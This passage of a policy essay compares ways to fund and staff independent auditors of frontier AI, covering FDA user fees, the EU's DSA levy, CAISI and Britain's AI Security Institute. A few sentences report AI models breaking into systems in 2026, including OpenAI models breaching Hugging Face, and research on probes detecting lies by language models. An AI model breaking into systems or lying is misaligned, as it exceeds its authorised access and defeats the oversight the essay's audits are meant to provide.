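Insurers also don't yet have the information they need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers claim to have exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the very uncertain risks of developing frontier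 models.

The government could insure losses that private insurers cannot cover. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which the government would insure developers above a certain computing threshold against disasters and charge each one according to its risk. The government can bear a much larger loss than any insurer, so it has more reason to price the whole risk. But it would face the same shortage of evidence as private insurers, and developers would lobby for lower charges. Trout also concedes that even a government could not be made to pay for a disaster that threatens human survival.

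### Auditors appointed and paid by government

The most direct way to end the conflict is for the government to do the testing itself. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed too dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but criticise the 18-month delay before most of it would take effect.

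A developer could not fire government evaluators, but it could hire them away with salaries the government cannot match. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, had far fewer resources than its British counterpart in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. A legislature could also underfund the evaluators. A president who controlled them could threaten a company with a bad result to pressure it for reasons unrelated to safety.

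As a compromise, the Under Secretary could assign a licensed IVO to each developer and pay it from a compulsory fee. This would keep private salaries and most of the FRONTIER Act's system, but the developer would no longer choose its auditor. Developers would probably object to showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen, especially one that also audits their competitors. The Under Secretary could also face pressure to assign lenient firms, so somebody outside the department would still need to check a sample of the audits.

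## Regulators financed by industry fees: the FDA and the EU's platform levy

A government can stop companies from choosing their own auditors by having its officials do the checking and making the companies pay for it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works largely this way. So do the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine can be sold in the United States, and the European Commission when it supervises large online platforms. The FDA renegotiates its terms with drug makers every five years, whereas the European Union (EU) set the main rules for its levy in a permanent law.

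### How drug makers came to pay for reviews

In 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients waited, and because a drug's patent kept running during the review, its maker lost a month of sales without cheaper competitors for each month of delay. Congress was unwilling to pay for faster reviews from the general budget, so in 1992 it passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which let the FDA charge drug makers for reviews. In return, the FDA promised to decide on most applications by a deadline.

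Companies pay the fee for a decision, which can be a refusal. Since Congress revised the act in 1997, the FDA has aimed to decide on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority ones within six. No law requires it to meet these targets. By 2001 the average review had fallen to 19 months, which was still longer than the targets, probably because the FDA often asks for more evidence and the company then has to apply again.

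A company now pays the FDA $4,600,753 to submit a new drug application with clinical data, 1.7% less than a year earlier, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. These application fees supply 20% of the programme's revenue, and annual fees on drugs already on the market supply the other 80%. The annual fee was $442,213 per drug in fiscal year 2026. The FDA's revenue target for 2027 is about $1.5 billion before adjustments for inflation and other factors.

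User fees of all kinds provide about half of the FDA's budget (RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*). The share is probably higher for drug review, because the agency also does a lot of work that brings in little fee income, such as overseeing food safety. Congress can't shift the whole cost to industry, because the FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a set baseline (American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*).

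### The five-year negotiation

The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and it has done so six times. Before each renewal, the FDA asks the public for suggestions and then negotiates with the industry over a "commitment letter", which sets out what the agency will do with the money and how quickly. Congress has the final say, but the FDA and the companies have already agreed on the terms by the time it votes.

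The current fees expire on 30 September 2027. The FDA held a public meeting in July 2025, before its talks with the industry began. Al-Faruque reports in *PDUFA VIII* (2026) that a set of "America First" fee incentives was one of the two main issues in early 2026. The talks therefore cover more than the speed of reviews. The two sides finished their technical discussions in May.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that the FDA published the proposed letter on 14 August, held another public meeting in September and took comments until 16 October. The letter covers fiscal years 2028 to 2032 and keeps the existing review deadlines, according to MichBio's article *PDUFA VIII*. MichBio is a state affiliate of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group that helped lead the negotiations for the industry and supports the result. Congress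 still has to pass a law before the fees can continue.

### The value of faster reviews

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, weighed the benefits of faster drug approval against the safety risks. They estimated the economic value of getting drugs to market sooner and converted it into a gain equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that drugs submitted under the first two versions of the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of about 56,000 life-years, on what they call an extreme upper bound.

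The gain is less certain than it looks because nobody counted the people whom earlier treatment saved. A summary by Philipson and Sun puts the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion, part of which is extra profit for drug makers. This range matches the life-year figures if a year of life is worth $100,000. At $300,000 per year, a value the researchers also used, the gain is only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the low end is barely above the 56,000 lost.

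The estimate of harm may also be far too low. It relies on reports to the FDA from patients, doctors and companies who suspect that a drug has hurt someone, and many cases are never reported. From these reports, Philipson and colleagues estimated that the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, caused 1,349 deaths. Graham and colleagues (2005) instead used the medical records of patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health-care provider. They estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationwide and that 44% of them were fatal, which would mean about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. At 16.2 lost years per death, the figure Philipson and colleagues used, the years lost to Vioxx alone would exceed the whole gain.

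| Estimate | Life-years |
|---|---|
| Gained from faster access to drugs | 180,000 to 310,000 |
| Lost to all withdrawn drugs, upper bound from reported cases | About 56,000 |
| Lost to Vioxx alone, using the patient records | 627,000 to 998,000 |

Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, replied that Graham's figures came from a mathematical model full of assumptions and were "not real deaths". A stronger defence of PDUFA is that nobody knows whether the FDA would have rejected Vioxx without it. If a slower review had also missed the heart risk, it would only have postponed the deaths. The Vioxx figures therefore don't show that PDUFA did more harm than good, but they do show that one mistake about a widely used product can cancel the benefits of many quick, correct decisions. This is also the main worry about approving frontier AI models quickly.

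### Approvals just before the deadline

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two Harvard colleagues looked for more direct evidence that deadlines affect safety. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used the approval times of all new drugs the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to see whether the timing of approvals changed when the deadlines were introduced. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

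Between 1993 and 2004, the FDA approved 97 drugs in those two-month windows. Serious safety problems later emerged with 14% of them (about 14 drugs), compared with 3% (six or seven) of the other 216 drugs it approved in the period, according to MM+M, a trade magazine. At the lower rate, only about three of the drugs approved near the deadline would have had serious problems.

The difference is too large to be likely by chance, but it doesn't prove that the deadlines caused it. Reviewers may take longest over drugs that worry them, which would be more likely to cause trouble under any system. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because drugs that missed the deadline took even longer, and they are in the safer group. It seems more likely that some reviewers with unresolved doubts approved a drug because time was running out.

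Philipson and Carpenter could both be right, since faster reviews may help patients on average even if a rush before the deadline lets some dangerous drugs through. Carpenter's team did not want to go back to slow reviews and argued, according to Psychiatric Times, that the FDA could be just as fast with more staff and less emphasis on deadlines. The proposed commitment letter would loosen deadlines slightly by letting the FDA extend a deadline once at its own discretion. That could help if reviewers feel free to use the extension, but the FDA will still have a target for how many decisions it makes on time.

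### The money and the seat at the table

Critics said from the start that PDUFA created a conflict of interest by making the FDA depend on drug makers' money. But no single drug maker has much financial leverage over the agency. One application fee is about 0.3% of the programme's revenue, and the company can't take its application to a more lenient regulator in the United States. The FDA also has little to gain financially from approving a particular drug, because the annual fee on one more product is about 0.03% of revenue and the agency adjusts its fees each year to meet an overall target.

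The industry has far more influence when the fees come up for renewal. Drug makers negotiate together, and the FDA cannot easily reject a deal because it would lose about $1.5 billion a year if the fees lapsed. Patients and doctors can speak at public meetings, but they have no fees to bargain with. The deadlines that Carpenter and colleagues studied were set in these negotiations.

An industry can pay for its regulator without having this role. Congress could make the fees permanent and set the deadlines itself after hearing from everyone affected. It could also impose deadlines on a tax-funded agency, whose reviewers might rush in the same way. The research can't show how much of the effect comes from the fees, the deadlines or the negotiations, because Congress introduced them together, just as the Gujarat experiment changed several things at once.

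The FDA has good reasons to consult drug companies. They know which questions hold up a review, and they have a strong incentive to complain about pointless delays. Without that pressure, an agency may be too cautious, because the public blames it for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices patients who died waiting for a good one. However, the FDA could consult companies the same way it consults patients, without making its budget depend on their agreement.

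### How the EU's levy works

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to supervise online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to children. The companies that run them pay for this supervision through an annual levy, which *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out in detail.

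Each year the Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year and divides the total among the services it supervises. If *C* is the estimated cost, *uᵢ* the number of users of service *i*, and *tᵢ* the share of the year for which the service is covered, then in simplified form its basic fee is

*fᵢ = C × uᵢtᵢ / Σuⱼtⱼ*.

A company's total fee cannot exceed 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit in the previous year, so a company with no profit pays nothing. Companies below the cap must cover any shortfall in proportion to their basic fees.

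The Commission charged platform companies €58.2 million in 2024 (Euronews, 2025). Meta expected its share to be €11 million, or about 19% of the total (Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025)). The money was for supervision in 2025, but the Commission spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired 80 new staff later than planned, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It will subtract the €15.7 million surplus from its estimated costs for 2027, which will reduce the companies' fees. It charged €54.8 million in 2025, and every company paid on time.

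This surplus shows that a levy can raise money faster than a regulator can hire staff. The Commission had the equivalent of 138 full-time staff on this work in 2025, two-thirds of them on temporary or limited contracts. An official cost the Commission about €238,000 a year, including office space, computing and social contributions. That is well below the $1 million a year that Thomas estimates for a good AI engineer, and a levy doesn't change the Commission's pay scales.

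### The court case over counting users

Companies have challenged the levy in court. TikTok objected to how the Commission counted its users for the 2023 fee. The Commission had used estimates from two data firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, because platforms counted their users in different ways and some kept their figures confidential. An early draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2022), would have relied on official designation decisions and the companies' own published figures, but the final version allowed the Commission to use any information available to it.

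In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, accepted that the Commission could use one method for all companies and did not have to rely on their figures. But it ruled that the Commission should have set out the method in a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament and national governments can block, rather than in an annex to each company's bill. The court therefore annulled TikTok's 2023 fee decision and did the same for Meta.

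The companies did not get their money back straight away. The court found no error in their basic duty to pay, and it worried that immediate refunds could leave the Commission unable to do its job. It kept the decisions in force until the Commission corrected the problem, but for no more than 12 months after the judgment became final.

The Commission appealed against both rulings, so that period had not begun when it reported on the cases in March 2026. By then, eleven cases were pending against the levy for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat had joined Meta and TikTok in challenging it. In February, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* that the Commission had given lower priority to writing a method for counting users. That choice is hard to defend, since the same weakness could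 affect each year's bills.

### Whether a fixed formula avoids the FDA's problem

The EU's formula removes the negotiation that the FDA goes through every five years. The levy has no expiry date, and companies can't bargain over what the Commission does with the money. They can challenge their share in court, but winning doesn't make the Commission supervise them less strictly. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, more than twice the total it had charged all the platforms that year. The fine shows that a regulator funded by industry fees can still punish a company that pays them, though one fine doesn't prove that the Commission is independent.

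However, the formula fixes how companies divide the cost but not the total, so they could still lobby the Commission to plan for a smaller staff. Companies and foreign governments can also press the EU to change the law.

The Commission also faces less pressure to work quickly than the FDA, because a platform can keep operating while it is under investigation and loses little if the work is slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against X in December 2023, two years before the fine. A drug maker can't sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so it cares a great deal about speed. An AI regulator that had to approve models before release would face the same pressure as the FDA, even with a permanent levy. Developers would probably ask legislators for deadlines, and testers would then have to decide what to do with a model that still worried them at the deadline.

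A law could reduce that danger by stating that a missed deadline does not count as approval, and by letting the regulator extend the deadline when test results are unclear. Developers would object that a regulator could then delay them indefinitely. Letting them appeal to a court or an independent panel after a certain time would give them some protection without forcing the testers to guess.

### A levy on AI developers

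On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which will bring OpenAI, a frontier developer, within the DSA levy once the new duties take effect around the end of the year. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation concerns ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The Commission will examine risks to elections, children and public security, among others, but it will be supervising a service that people use. Even a dangerous model would add nothing to the user count if OpenAI ran it only inside the company.

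Now suppose that an AI regulator needed $100 million a year and raised it under the same cap of 0.05% of worldwide profit. The developers would need combined profits of at least

$100 million ÷ 0.0005 = $200 billion.

Two large technology groups that each made a profit of $100 billion could cover the whole cost by paying $50 million each. Developers making losses would pay nothing, however many there were. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million per engineer, the $100 million would pay for at most 100 engineers, even if the regulator spent nothing on computing or offices.

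Profit is a poor basis for this levy. A specialist developer that spends all its revenue on larger training runs may report no profit for years and pay nothing, although it could be building the most dangerous models. Its richer competitors would have to pay for its supervision. If they also reached the cap, the regulator would have to draw on the general budget or do less.

The number of users also poorly predicts how much work a developer creates for the regulator. A charge based on AI development spending, which the FRONTIER Act already uses to sort companies into tiers, would match that work better. It would rise with the size of a company's projects, whether or not they had produced a profit or a public product. Companies could still try to label the spending as something else, so the regulator would need access to their accounts.

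Any regulator funded by a levy also needs public money at the start. The Commission began work on the DSA before it had collected any fees, and the EU's general budget paid for much of that early work. A new AI regulator would likewise have to hire staff and determine which companies owed what before the first payments arrived.

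## Publicly funded AI evaluation in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain pay for AI testing from public budgets. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Both test frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but neither is a regulator, and neither can make a developer hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a launch.

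### How the institutes test models

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release and study them afterwards. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

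Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. A public chatbot may refuse to answer a question about nerve agents even though it could answer it well, and someone who stole the model or got around its safeguards could get that answer.

Some of these answers are hard to judge without specialist knowledge, so CAISI runs a taskforce called TRAINS, which includes experts from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). The agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, which matters if a correct answer would be secret.

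CAISI can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download them. It has published research on serious security vulnerabilities in models from China's DeepSeek, and has compared leading Chinese models with American ones. This work is useful to a business deciding whether to adopt a cheap Chinese model. It is also easier for CAISI than criticising an American developer, which could stop cooperating.

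The British institute likewise tests models before release and shares results with CAISI, and the two sometimes test a model together (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*, 2026). In 2025 Britain and Singapore led an international test of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for it and translated test data into Kiswahili (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). Testing in several languages can reveal safeguards that work only in English.

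Voluntary access is quick to arrange and avoids legal disputes over what the government may see. But a developer can give testers too little time, withhold a model or end the arrangement. Unlike auditors paid by the developer, public testers don't depend on it for their salaries, but they still depend on it for access to its next model.

### Small budgets

Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about half of one percent of NIST's total funding. NIST received $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for full funding of NIST's AI work.

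In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. CAISI can't spend even the $20 million until Congress appropriates it in another law.

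Three weeks earlier, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) had released a broader draft law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its funding bills for fiscal 2027 on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The committee Republicans' summary of the relevant bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate amount for CAISI. That looks like a large cut for NIST, although this total and the earlier one may not count the same things. When Congress is late in passing funding bills, it usually provides temporary funding at about the previous year's level, which makes it hard to hire for a body that is supposed to grow.

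Winter and Bullock put the British institute's funding at roughly ten times CAISI's, which suggests something like $100 million a year. Both sums are small beside what developers spend. DeepSeek, which is known for training models cheaply, apparently spent a little under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1. CAISI's entire 2026 budget would not have paid for two such runs. A company that barely qualified as very large under the FRONTIER Act would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, more than 300 times CAISI's budget. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so governments don't have to match this spending, but they do have to compete with developers for the same staff.

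### How a government buys expertise

Winter and Bullock write that company pay can exceed government salaries "by orders of magnitude". Thomas estimates $1 million a year for a good AI engineer. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computing. If a public tester cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people, $20 million for 80 and $100 million for 400.

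Some people will accept lower pay to do public work or to see models that few others can. The British institute has made hiring researchers from frontier developers a performance target under both Conservative and Labour governments. These recruits know how the models work, but they may have friends at the companies they test, or own shares in them. Requiring them to sell the shares would reduce the conflict of interest while letting the institute keep their expertise.

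Special hiring authority lets an agency skip parts of the normal recruitment process and sometimes pay more, often for a limited number of posts. The House bill would cap how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, because the right number was not yet clear.

A government can also borrow or hire experts without making them permanent officials.

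| Route | Who employs the expert | Who directs the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special hiring | The agency | The agency | Limits on pay and posts |
| Secondment | Usually the expert's normal employer | The agency, for a fixed period | The expert expects to go back |
| Contract | An outside evaluator | The evaluator, within terms the agency sets | The evaluator may also want work from developers |
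| Grant | A university or nonprofit | The researchers | The agency can't count on an urgent answer |
| Bounty | Nobody | The experts themselves | It finds flaws but can't show that there are none |

Winter and Bullock propose changing the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and state governments, so that agencies could also borrow them from companies. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call in during an emergency. A reserve would cost little between emergencies, but many of its members would probably work for the developers involved.

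Contracts suit planned work, such as an assessment by METR or Apollo Research, and grants suit research into new tests. A bounty pays only for a result. For example, a government might offer $50,000 to the first person who gets a model to give usable instructions for making a toxin. The government would need a secure way to receive the model's answer.

Outside experts need legal protection as well as money. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a safe harbour, a rule that protects good-faith testing. A civil servant can normally rely on the government's lawyers, but a contractor would need a law or contract that requires the government to defend authorised work and bars the developer from closing accounts in retaliation.

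If an audit might lead to a fine or a ban, the agency should direct the expert, and an official should make the final decision. This would also fit the constitutional limits on private regulators that FINRA has faced. The expert could still collect the evidence, explain it in court and publish a disagreement with the official's decision, if the contract allowed it.

### Which tests the government should run itself

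*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine fields, including aviation, medical software, company accounts, nuclear cybersecurity and online platforms. For each, it records who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

Public bodies did more of this work in fields that the researchers rated more critical. A field is critical if an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, companies' claims are expensive to verify, and the audit uses sensitive information. Public bodies were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market, since an agency can examine a handful of companies more easily than thousands. In aviation, public bodies play a large part in all three tasks. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges the auditors.

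The researchers recommend dividing AI audits in a similar way. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In a white-box test, the tester can also examine the model's internal calculations, and a grey-box test gives partial access to them. Public bodies, or specialists they appoint, should take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests of critical risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Private auditors under public supervision could run standard black-box tests and most audits of a company's management and security.

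This division makes sense because the deepest tests produce the most dangerous information, and there are few enough frontier developers for a public body to handle. But the comparison only describes how governments divide the work and does not measure whether any arrangement makes people safer. Aviation is an awkward model because Boeing's own employees did most of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

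AI's place in the comparison is also unclear. The researchers rated each field from 1 to 3 on several factors, including criticality, market concentration and the skills an audit requires, and averaged the ratings. Accounting scored 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could be fairly close to accounting or above nuclear cybersecurity. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 make the lower scores harder to defend.

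Stein and colleagues estimated how many staff a public AI auditor would need by scaling the staffing in other fields to the size of the American generative AI industry, which was worth an estimated $25 billion in 2024.

| Field | Public auditing staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250 to 400 |
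| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Accounting | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a large country would need hundreds of people if AI remains highly critical and concentrated in a few companies. This estimate is rough because an industry's revenue is a poor guide to how many audits it needs. They also estimate more directly that a single threat could require up to a dozen auditors. Covering ten threats could therefore take 120 people. At $250,000 each, they would cost $30 million a year, which is three times CAISI's limit for 2026 and 50% more than the House bill would authorise. Stein and colleagues would pay for public and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees.

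### Access, data and computing power

A well-staffed institute could still fail if it can't examine the model properly. Goyal and colleagues measured how far extra data or computing power can make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internal workings the probe could see (*ℓ*), how many queries it could make (*n*), and how many parameters it had (*p*), which stood in for computing power. Let *P(ℓ, n, p)* be the best performance they found with a given combination. If

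*P(ℓ₁, n₁, p₁) = P(ℓ₂, n₂, p₂)*,

the two combinations are equally useful for that audit. For example, if 1,000 queries without internal access worked as well as 100 queries with it, a developer could offer the extra queries and keep its internal workings private.

How well data and computing power can substitute for access to a model depends on what the auditor is looking for. When the probes measured bias in small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories), data and computing power helped more than access. Access was decisive in a second experiment, in which a dishonest developer reported the model's response to one input as its response to another. In a third, which tested whether probes could detect lies by four large language models, access to one layer of a model's internal calculations was crucial, but further layers added little. For kinds of lies absent from the probes'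 training data, more access did not always help, while more computing power did.

The second result is a warning for any institute that relies on voluntary access. A developer might give testers a safer model than the one it planned to sell, and asking that model more questions might not expose the substitution. However, the first two experiments used small models built for the study, so their exact trade-offs may not apply to frontier systems.

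Adan and colleagues examined who controlled the resources for 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa, and what roles ten national institutes played in three joint testing exercises. They consider an evaluator independent only if it can judge and publish without undue influence, run and repeat its tests, and continue the work over time. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the money, computing, data or model access were at most partly independent. In the joint exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but the published records don't show it running a model.

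CAISI and the British institute are only partly independent. They can design and run their own tests, but developers decide which unreleased models they can examine and for how long. A legal right of access would fix that, but it would not protect an institute from interference by its own government.

### Political control of the testers

The US Commerce Department created CAISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). A body with both jobs may hesitate to publish a finding that would hurt an American company.

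CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as director after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes Burns's removal to his Anthropic connection and counts Fall as the third testing chief to leave in about a year. An institute that keeps changing directors will struggle to build long-term testing programmes or recruit experts with secure jobs elsewhere.

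On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order lets the NSA decide which models are covered, but developers submit them voluntarily (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

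Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible. In his letter, he argues that open findings help researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model attacks a power grid would help attackers. But if the government publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were good or whether officials ignored a bad result. A short public summary without the dangerous details would avoid much of this problem.

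Governments also want powerful AI for themselves. The Daily Signal, citing Axios, reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had shared with only about 40 organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. The NSA therefore has an interest in the same abilities it would be testing for. This probably makes it a good judge of what a model can do, but may also make it too willing to accept the risks of a model it finds useful.

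A developer may also worry that the government will use test results against it in an unrelated dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and the influence of outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. Companies that distrust the government are likely to share less information with it when sharing is voluntary.

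Congress could reduce these risks by establishing CAISI in law, funding it for several years at a time and requiring it to publish summaries of its findings. It could also keep CAISI's testers separate from the agencies that buy AI for military and intelligence work. A fixed term for the director would help less, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss the director anyway.

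### Building capacity before strict rules

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build the ability to regulate AI before they decide on strict rules, an approach they call "radical optionality". They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody can predict its risks and benefits well, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that building a competent institution takes years. A government that waits until the danger is obvious would have to act in a hurry, without the people or information it needs.

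They would therefore begin with measures that place little burden on developers. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information privately to the government, and the law would protect employees who warned officials about serious dangers. Governments would expand their own testing, pay for outside evaluators and hire more experts than they currently need. The reporting could be light. According to Winter and Bullock, an earlier federal proposal would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

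One argument against writing detailed rules now is that the technology can make them obsolete. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek's much cheaper model showed that a highly capable system might fall below that threshold. An agency with expert staff could have updated the definition faster than a legislature.

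The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparation, and argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost many times over. That depends on the size of the risk. Suppose an oversight body costs $100 million a year and has a 5% chance of being effective. If it would then remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, its expected benefit is

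0.05 × 0.001 × $1 trillion = $50 million a year,

or half its cost. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the expected benefit is $500 million, five times the cost. The argument is strong for anyone who thinks that a catastrophe is reasonably likely, and it easily supports a budget of $100 million. It doesn't support unlimited spending, because each extra dollar buys less once an agency has hired the best available people.

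A larger agency could also do harm. Winter and Bullock accept that officials with more power may regulate too early or use that power to punish political enemies. They therefore favour testing and information-gathering over new emergency powers, and want elected politicians to supervise the agencies. Testing is harder to abuse than a power to seize a model, but supervision by elected politicians is a weak safeguard when those same politicians are redirecting the tests.

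Winter and Bullock also point out that licensed private auditors would still need a competent government office to supervise them.

The essay appeared in April 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Someone who sees that breach as a sign of serious danger could accept the essay's case for building capacity but reject its advice to hold off on strict rules. Building capacity also takes longer than passing a law, so a government that wanted strict rules immediately would need to start hiring just as urgently.

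## Governments that issue their currency and governments that must raise money

The American and British governments give their AI testers little money, but neither can run out of its own currency. Both are currency issuers, which means they spend money that they create and that floats against other currencies. New York State is a currency user. It can run out of dollars because it cannot create them and must raise them through taxes, charges or borrowing. Italy and the other euro-area countries are also currency users, since no national government controls the euro.

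Modern Monetary Theory (MMT) is the school of economics that most emphasizes the distinction between governments that issue their currency and those that only use it. Its supporters hold that real resources and inflation, not revenue, limit what a currency issuer can spend. Most economists accept the distinction but think that an issuer still has to pay for its spending sooner or later. Suppose that a government wants to spend $100 million a year on auditing frontier AI developers, ten times what Congress allowed CAISI for 2026.

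Economists usually summarise a government's budget as

*G + iB = T + ΔB + ΔM*,

where *G* is spending on programmes, *iB* is interest on existing debt, *T* is taxes and charges, *ΔB* is new borrowing and *ΔM* is newly created money. For a currency user, *ΔM* is zero. Both schools accept the equation as bookkeeping. They disagree about whether an issuer must find the money on the right-hand side before it can spend.

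### The same payment in three places

In the United States, Congress would first appropriate the $100 million. Its "pay-as-you-go" rules require it to offset the cost of some new laws, but these rules apply to tax cuts and to mandatory spending such as pensions (Nersisyan, 2024, *Resource Constraints and Economic Policy*). Auditors funded by a yearly appropriation would instead compete with other agencies for a share of the total that Congress sets.

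When the agency paid an auditor, the Treasury would instruct the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, to reduce the balance in the Treasury's account and credit the auditor's bank, which would credit the auditor. The MMT economist Tcherneva stresses in *Whatever It Takes* that the government never waits for a taxpayer's cheque to clear or for a lender to agree during this process. That is true of each payment, but the Treasury has to keep money in its account, and the Fed does not give it an overdraft. The Treasury therefore tops up the account with taxes and by selling bonds to private buyers. The Fed can later buy those bonds from investors with money it creates, which is a large part of why investors trust the government to repay.

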